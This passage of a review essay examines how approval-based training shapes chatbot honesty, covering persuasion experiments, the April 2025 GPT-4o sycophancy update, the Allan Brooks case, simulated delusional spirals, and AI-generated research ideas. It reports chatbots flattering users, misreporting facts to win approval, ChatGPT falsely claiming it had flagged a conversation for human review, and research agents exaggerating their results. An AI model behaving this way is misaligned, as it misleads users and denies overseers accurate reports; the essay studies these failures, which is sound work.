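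The reply is less convincing about why the chatbot was not shown the story, because an evaluator's lack of time is no reason to withhold the passage from the model that has to answer questions about it. The main text presents the procedure as a standard form of RLHF and does not discuss the story's absence, although a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs without it. Readers would reasonably have taken the result as evidence about ordinary training, but it is better evidence about what happens when neither the chatbot nor its judge has the facts.

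Chandna and colleagues nevertheless accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory, and say it has happened in products trained on users' reactions, such as the 2025 ChatGPT update. They distinguish these reactions from the ratings of paid annotators. An annotator can follow written instructions and spend time checking, while a user who clicks "thumbs up" is often just reporting how the answer felt. They question whether standard training on annotators' ratings produces much misleading behaviour.

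### What carries over to current models

In both studies, whoever gave the reward could not check the answer. The simulated customer saw only prices, and the reward model for the reading test had no story. When the critics supplied the story, approval and accuracy rose together. Similarly, InstructGPT made up less on tasks where raters could compare its answer with a passage. Training on approval seems much safer when the person or model giving it can see the relevant facts.

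The shopping experiment is the better evidence that training on approval can make a chatbot less truthful, because its chatbot had the facts and still misreported them. It also gave similar results with two generations of Llama. But its reward encouraged misreporting unusually strongly, because it depended entirely on the satisfaction of a customer who couldn't check anything. Developers of commercial chatbots usually combine several kinds of reward, including mechanical checks where the task allows them.

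All the chatbots trained in these experiments had about 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Current models are far more capable. They find the right answer more often, so they can win approval with correct answers where a weaker model would need a convincing wrong one. When they are wrong, though, their arguments may be harder to fault. The two experiments don't show which effect is larger, so their percentages are not estimates of how often current chatbots mislead people.

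The simulated customers rated their satisfaction, and the evaluators judged whether an answer was correct. Neither team asked whether an answer felt insightful or profound, so applying the results to felt insight is an inference, though a reasonable one where raters have no more access to the facts than the simulated customers did.

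## Chatbots, persuasion and unwarranted certainty

A chatbot can persuade people while leaving them unsure, or make them confident of something false. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that a new bypass will reduce traffic in her town. If a chatbot raises her estimate to 60%, it has partly persuaded her, but she is still unsure. If it raises her estimate to 95%, she is also confident. She is right if traffic falls because of the bypass. Her confidence is unwarranted if it exceeds what her evidence supports, even if she turns out to be right.

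Most experiments measure only part of this. Persuasion studies measure how much people's opinions change, and trust studies measure how sure people are that an answer is correct.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final rating of people who had these conversations and that of a control group who did not.

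GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message, making conversation 41% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive. In one, they trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a form of best-of-N sampling with persuasion as the rating. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

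| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

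Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Giving the models personal information added only 0.43 points, although many people worry that chatbots will tailor arguments to individuals.

The number of factual claims in a conversation explained much of the variation in persuasion. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The researchers used a language model with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

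A chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. It would make an estimated 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, for the average setting. A person would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims had no effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to how much evidence a chatbot offers, and a chatbot made to offer more of it makes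 more mistakes.

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so the study cannot show whether people moved towards the truth. Even 15 accurate claims can mislead if they all support the same side.

### Training a model to win an audience

Businesses have good reasons to train models on what attracts customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this affects honesty in two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama and Qwen. The models were told to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

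For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two texts. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between them. The audience saw only the texts, so it could not check them against the product description or the article. In one training method, the model learned to imitate the winning texts. In a second method, text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o looked for false claims in texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. These are the results for text feedback:

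| Task | Model | Wins against its original version | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. One of the trained model's sales pitches included the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. But the rates started low, so the relative increases sound more dramatic than the changes. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media in the paper's summary is the rise in the last row, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27.

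The summary also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from training on imitation of winning texts, and the rise comes from training with text feedback. Imitation alone raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen.

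The effect also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose in only one of the four training runs.

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to its 55.9% success rate with simulated customers, so its success carried over to real people, at least in sales. It is less clear that false claims helped. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often after training, but its success rate hardly rose. This suggests that the misleading claims were partly a side effect of training, as they may also have been in the political conversations.

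### Longer explanations and trust

A chatbot can gain unearned trust by giving longer explanations, even without training in persuasion. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

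To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce this result half the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the correct answer higher 59% to 60% of the time. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it did not reach the reader.

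In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the chatbot was. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the shortest). The models had chosen their answers before writing the explanations, so the extra words could not have made the answers more accurate.

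A longer explanation ought to help readers who know the subject, because it gives them more to check, but most of these participants did not know enough to check it. When they rejected the chatbot's answer to an exam question and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of the same questions.

People did pay attention to phrases such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of a chatbot using such phrases only when it assigned a low probability to its answer. To do this, they kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the probability. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the chatbot's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell a reader which answer is right.

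### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from users can also mislead the company that collects them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. It had made the model more sycophantic, meaning the model flattered and agreed with users at the expense of the truth. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

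OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up data.

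Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it, though some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The shopping assistant described earlier had a similar fault, because its simulated customers gave their ratings before they knew what they had bought. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when its metrics look good.

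### A mathematical discovery that wasn't

The problem continued after the update was withdrawn. A week later, on 6 May 2025, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes what happened, using Brooks's account and the transcript. Brooks, who had not finished high school, remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". After 36 messages, it told him that he had "pierced the veil".

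The idea grew into "chronoarithmics", a supposed theory in which numbers gain new properties over time. ChatGPT told Brooks the theory offered a new approach to the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. It then said the two of them had broken the codes that protect banks and governments, and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to security agencies in Canada and the United States. He asked many times whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that he was not.

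Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the conversation lasted about three weeks and came to more than a million words. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who studied it, ran OpenAI's detection tools on a part with more than 200 messages. According to Milton, the tools found unwavering agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's messages and praise for Brooks's uniqueness in 91%. These figures come from one conversation that went badly wrong, so they don't describe ordinary use.

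A different chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing in his theory, though not the first time he asked. When he first described the theory in a leading way, Gemini replied that, if it worked, his mind would be "operating on a level almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he asked a neutral question about how likely such a discovery was to be mistaken. This time Gemini said the chance that the discovery was real was close to zero. It said ChatGPT was probably playing along with his excitement and could not have solved the codes it claimed to have. For half an hour, Brooks passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT said that the discovery was false.

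Even then, ChatGPT continued to produce false statements, including that it had reported its conversation with Brooks to OpenAI for human review. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. OpenAI also said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

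Gemini argued mainly that the discovery was improbable, rather than identifying an error in it. Anyone could have tested the claim about codes more decisively by encrypting a message and asking Brooks to read it. One cryptographer sent him some puzzles but then stopped replying. People in the laboratory could expose a false insight about an anagram by counting letters, but Brooks did not know enough mathematics or programming to check what ChatGPT gave him.

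Improbable discoveries sometimes turn out to be real. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who found new proof strategies in long conversations with chatbots, much as Brooks thought he had. Unlike Brooks, they could check the result themselves or with software that verifies proofs.

It is hard to say how common cases like Brooks's are. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. But some of them would have had these symptoms without a chatbot, and people can wrongly believe they have made a discovery without being ill.

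### How agreement can produce certainty

Brooks may have reasoned well and still been misled. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an agreeable chatbot could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, if that person mistakes its examples for independent evidence.

Suppose a gardener thinks a plant food is equally likely to work or do nothing. If it works, 80% of treated plants thrive; if not, 50% do. He tells a chatbot his guess and asks for a report about a treated plant. An unbiased chatbot would report on a real plant, but a sycophantic one makes up a plant that fits his guess. If he guesses the food works, the made-up plant has an 80% chance of thriving.

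By the ordinary rules of probability, a report of a thriving plant should raise his belief that the food works from 50% to 62%, and a report of a failing plant should lower it to 29%. If he guessed that the food works, his belief will rise to 55% on average. If he guessed that it doesn't, it will fall to 45%. Many gardeners who start with the same doubts and guess either way will still average 50%, so as a group they have learned nothing. In general, if h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what people knew at the start and d₁ is the chatbot's example, then:

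Average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

But each gardener becomes surer of his own guess. If the chatbot keeps making up plants for the gardener who guessed that the food works, and eight of the first ten thrive, he becomes 87% sure he is right, even if the food is useless.

Batista and Griffiths tested this idea with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants had to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Many people guess something like "add two each time", but the rule was just that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated the chance that they were right from 0 to 100. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the later sequences:

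| Later sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "add two each time" and then sees 8-10-12 has no reason to reconsider, but 40-6-18 would refute the guess. People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident and rarely found the rule. Those who saw random sequences found it five times as often. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was reasonable because most of them were still wrong.

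More people dropped out of the group with random sequences (16.1% did not give a final rating), but even if every dropout had failed, about a quarter of the group would have found the rule. Some of the other differences are less certain. The gap between 8.4% and 14.1%, for example, could easily be due to chance.

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Praise therefore seems to have mattered less than whether the sequences could prove a guess wrong. The experiment also had no group who worked without a chatbot. People working alone on this puzzle also tend to try sequences that fit their guess, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 made participants any worse at it.

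### Spirals in simulated conversations

The gardener's chatbot invented its evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations to find out whether a chatbot that reports only true facts could also mislead people. Their simulated user starts with no opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vaccine is safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

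1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as she believes it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. When it is being sycophantic, it picks or invents whatever best supports the user's stated opinion. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
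4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. To become that sure, the user has to hear 12 more facts for the falsehood than for the truth. Users almost never became that sure with an impartial chatbot, but they did in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies raised the rate significantly.

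Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the user states the false opinion, a truthful but always sycophantic chatbot can still support her if at least one of its two facts favours that opinion, which happens 64% of the time. When she states the true opinion, it reports a fact for the falsehood only if both facts favour the falsehood, which happens 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she will hear more facts for it than against it, and each round will, on average, make her surer.

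Warning users also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works but not how often theirs was sycophantic. These users were misled much less often than unwarned ones. They were safest with very sycophantic chatbots, because constant agreement made the sycophancy easy to detect. Chatbots that were sycophantic in 10% to 50% of their replies still misled them more often than an impartial one did. A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous to these users than one that made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to notice.

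In these simulations, the user has no other source of information, whereas real people can ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. But when Brooks's brother told him to snap out of it, Brooks believed ChatGPT instead. He also suspected at one point that it was just hyping him up, but carried on. The simulations support the limited conclusion that people don't have to be gullible or careless for an agreeable chatbot to mislead them.

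### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The same abilities can also bring people closer to the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a study whose title gives its result. Believers in a conspiracy theory have often heard only one side, so a chatbot can present counterevidence they have never had to address.

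The political experiments also suggest that persuasion doesn't depend on falsehood. Training the Llama models on earlier persuasive conversations made their claims more accurate without making them less persuasive. A developer who wanted a chatbot to be both convincing and honest might not have to sacrifice much of either, but would have to measure accuracy separately, because a change in people's opinions doesn't show whether the chatbot's claims were accurate.

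Users can do something similar by changing what they ask for. In the number puzzle, people became less sure of their guesses when they saw sequences that contradicted them. Someone with a new theory could ask a chatbot for the strongest evidence against it, or present it as a stranger's work. Brooks got a useful answer from Gemini when he stopped asking as the theory's author, though his two questions are only one example and chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days.

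## Research ideas that look good and research ideas that work

Experts can judge a research idea twice, first by reading the proposal and again after someone has tried it to see whether it works. Few other kinds of writing allow this comparison, since nobody can carry out, for example, a remark about the nature of consciousness.

A group at Stanford University made the comparison in two studies, using ideas from researchers and from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current ones, so the studies are now most useful as evidence about judging ideas by reading them.

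### Rating the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language-technology researchers $300 each to write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. For each idea, they had Claude produce one on the same topic, such as reducing social bias. Claude wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, then compared the ideas in pairs and kept the winners. When tested on pairs of real conference submissions, this ranking method picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71% of the time. The procedure was therefore similar to best-of-N sampling, with predicted reviewer opinion as the rating.

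All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small test after this rewriting, experts did no better than chance at telling which ideas came from AI. But the AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones.

Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84 (d ≈ 0.45). The AI ideas also scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness and overall quality, and slightly lower for feasibility, but chance could explain those differences.

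The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Most came up with theirs during the ten days they had for the task, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed very little. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing and 72% for complete papers at a major conference.

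Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (r = .85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (r = .10).

### Carrying them out

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They could change details such as the test data, but not the proposed method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each submitted their code and a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the submissions, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores for the same 43 ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

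| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished paper | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but those differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

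Proposal scores mostly predicted the scores of finished papers poorly. Among the 24 AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting, though the sample is too small to measure this correlation precisely.

### Why the AI ideas lost more

Careless work on the AI ideas is unlikely to explain much of the result. The people who carried out those ideas spent fewer hours on them than the other group spent on theirs (94 against 113), but they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for keeping to the original idea.

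Some AI ideas also lost an attractive part when researchers carried them out. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a chatbot's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost human raters in this way. Si and colleagues found that their results still held when they left those six out.

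Reviewers were also stricter once they had results. Many who read only the proposals had assumed that the method would work, or said that their score depended on it. Those who read the finished papers could see that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing. This strictness probably explains why even the human ideas fell by 0.63 points overall. It can explain the larger fall of the AI ideas only if reviewers had given those proposals more benefit of the doubt.

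Chance may explain a good part of the difference. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the average for all AI ideas in the earlier study was about 5.5. The human ideas that people carried out had scored slightly below the human average. Some of these gaps probably came from luck with reviewers, which a second set of reviewers would not repeat. If the drop in effectiveness scores is measured from the averages for all ideas, the AI ideas lost about 1.1 points more than the human ideas, rather than 1.8 points more.

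That still leaves a substantial loss. The most likely reason is that the AI proposals had qualities that impressed readers but did not help the experiments. Claude's ranking step may have contributed by keeping the ideas that looked most like accepted papers. Testing this would require carrying out some of the ideas it rejected.

### AI judges and untested ideas

An AI judge that could pick promising ideas from their descriptions would save a lot of work. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested one on 26 pairs of ideas. Both ideas in each pair were developed from the same early version of a real project. One was the version the researchers went on to carry out, described without its results. The other was a language model's rewrite that nobody had tried. The same model wrote both descriptions. The judge, a newer language model, saw each pair in both orders,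 and its preference counted only if it chose the same idea both times.

| Criterion | Preferred the authors' version | Preferred the untested rewrite | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Excitement | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Feasibility | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Effectiveness | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Novelty, with a literature search | 13 | 9 | 4 |

The judge clearly favoured the authors' versions on novelty and excitement, so it did not simply prefer the rewrites. But it was split almost evenly on overall quality, and it leaned towards the rewrites on the two criteria that depend most on whether an idea works in practice. The rewrites were untested, and some might have worked. The test shows that the judge often could not tell from a description which idea someone had carried out, but 26 pairs are too few to show much more.

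Letting the judge search the literature reduced its preference for the authors' versions on novelty. The search found similar work for the authors' specific claims, while several claims in the rewrites were too general to match anything and so went unchallenged, much as unclear academic prose escapes criticism. Li and Chen recommend that a judge treat any claim it cannot match to the literature as unsupported.

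*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares AI judges with experts on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Even a perfect score would not show that the preferred proposals work, since the experts in the Stanford study preferred ideas that later lost their lead.

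*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by six models based on literature up to 2025, with research published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that research but did far worse on concrete approaches. This measure has its own weakness, because a good idea that nobody else pursued would score badly.

### Agents that write up their own research

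Current AI agents can carry out their own ideas and write the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference.

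Both rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented machines, but their judgement was much weaker. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. After a few ways of detecting changed data failed, one agent concluded that no method of that kind would work.

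The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Another, more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

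An AI paper can lack substance without having much appeal, and these papers did not fool anyone by sounding good. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their papers, and the agents dropped more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. But a second system, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

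*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents exaggerated their results. The agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, but the agents' write-ups claimed more success than they had achieved. Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had measured the improvement. Someone with only the write-up would have had to trust it or repeat the experiments.

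### Ideas scored by their results

AI does much better in tests where it can see how well each idea works and try again. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. A model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports a score, and the model decides what to try next. The final score comes from test data that the model never sees, so a well-written proposal scores well only if it works.

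Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems with the same coding agent and limit of 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

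This result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI research ideas only look good. But most of the ideas were modest. Another model compared 540 of the models' final solutions with published work and classified none as containing a new component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The human experts' solutions had no new components either, but 8% of them changed the structure of a known method, which models released before GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did.

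The models depended on feedback to some extent. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the solutions to four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in this comparison could still see their scores. Models were also less careful than the strongest experts about interpreting results. Those experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check a result.

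*TasteVal* also tested how well models can judge an experiment from its description. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier ones, and predicted what each would score. The simplest guess is that an experiment will score the same as the last one. The best models' errors were about halfway between the errors of that guess and the smallest errors that random variation between runs would allow. A description can therefore help predict whether an idea will work. Unlike an ordinary rating, each prediction is soon checked against a result, so a judge that is merely impressed by ambitious proposals will score badly.

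### Choosing the question

Mathematics offers an even stricter check than an experiment. AI has solved major open problems there, and the software Lean has verified some of the proofs. Mathematicians had already decided these problems were worth solving, so no rater had to judge whether the results were trivial.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his, but they mostly failed to pick better questions. Developers can train a model directly on valid proofs or better test scores, but to train it to choose better questions, they would have to rely on readers' opinions or wait, perhaps for years, to see what each question led to.

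## How people and AI judges rate literary-sounding text

No experiment or proof checker can measure the quality of a poem or short story, so developers who want a chatbot to write better literary prose have to rely on opinions, often those of AI judges. Both AI judges and human readers can favour a text for reasons that have little to do with its content.

### AI judges on the profundity scale

In an early test, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) gave six language models the same task as the people in the profundity studies. For *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, they asked the models to rate, from 1 to 5, the profundity of 30 of the published nonsense statements, ten dull statements and ten motivational ones. GPT-4 gave the nonsense an average of 3.70, between "fairly" and "definitely" profound, while people had given it 2.56. The models rated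 60 new nonsense statements about the same, so familiarity with the published ones is unlikely to explain the result.

GPT-4 ranked the three kinds of statement in the same order as people did, with dull statements lowest, nonsense in the middle and motivational quotations highest. It rated all three higher than people did, by similar amounts, so it was more receptive but not clearly worse at discrimination. It could still pick the deeper of two texts, but a developer who kept every text it scored above 3 would keep a lot of nonsense. Most of the other models overrated the nonsense in particular, which is a failure of discrimination. Tk-Instruct underrated everything, including the motivational quotations.

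Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help, but giving it one or three examples first brought its ratings of the nonsense down to the human level and left its other ratings about the same. GPT-4 could evidently recognise this kind of sentence once the examples gave some indication of what the researchers were looking for.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues also compared Llama-2 with and without RLHF. The RLHF version rated every kind of statement higher, which the researchers call a hint that RLHF makes models too credulous. This evidence is limited because it comes from one pair of models, and some of the difference may come from the earlier training stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

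### Heilig's three-sentence scene

Those six models are long out of date, but much newer ones have shown a similar weakness. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reported in March 2026 that Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich had tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the latest at the time. He began with three short, plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from several categories, such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each out of 10.

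The most extreme versions were close to nonsense. The models gave a high rating to one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Heilig found that the models consistently preferred nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. The Star does not report the size of this effect.

An altered version may deserve a higher score than the original, since the original scene is flat and a little film noir might improve it. By the end of the series, though, a reader can no longer tell that the scene contains a man, a street or a camera. The models may have scored the text on a fairly literal reading of the question, since the sentence does sound literary and "literary quality" does not obviously require a text to make sense.

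Heilig also found that adding decorative nonsense to an argument could raise or lower a model's evaluation of it. This result is harder to excuse, because nonsense gives no reason to believe a conclusion and so should never have improved the evaluation.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT labelling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. His published examples may instead simply have entered the training data. Either way, a model that recognises particular phrases has not necessarily become better at judging new ones.

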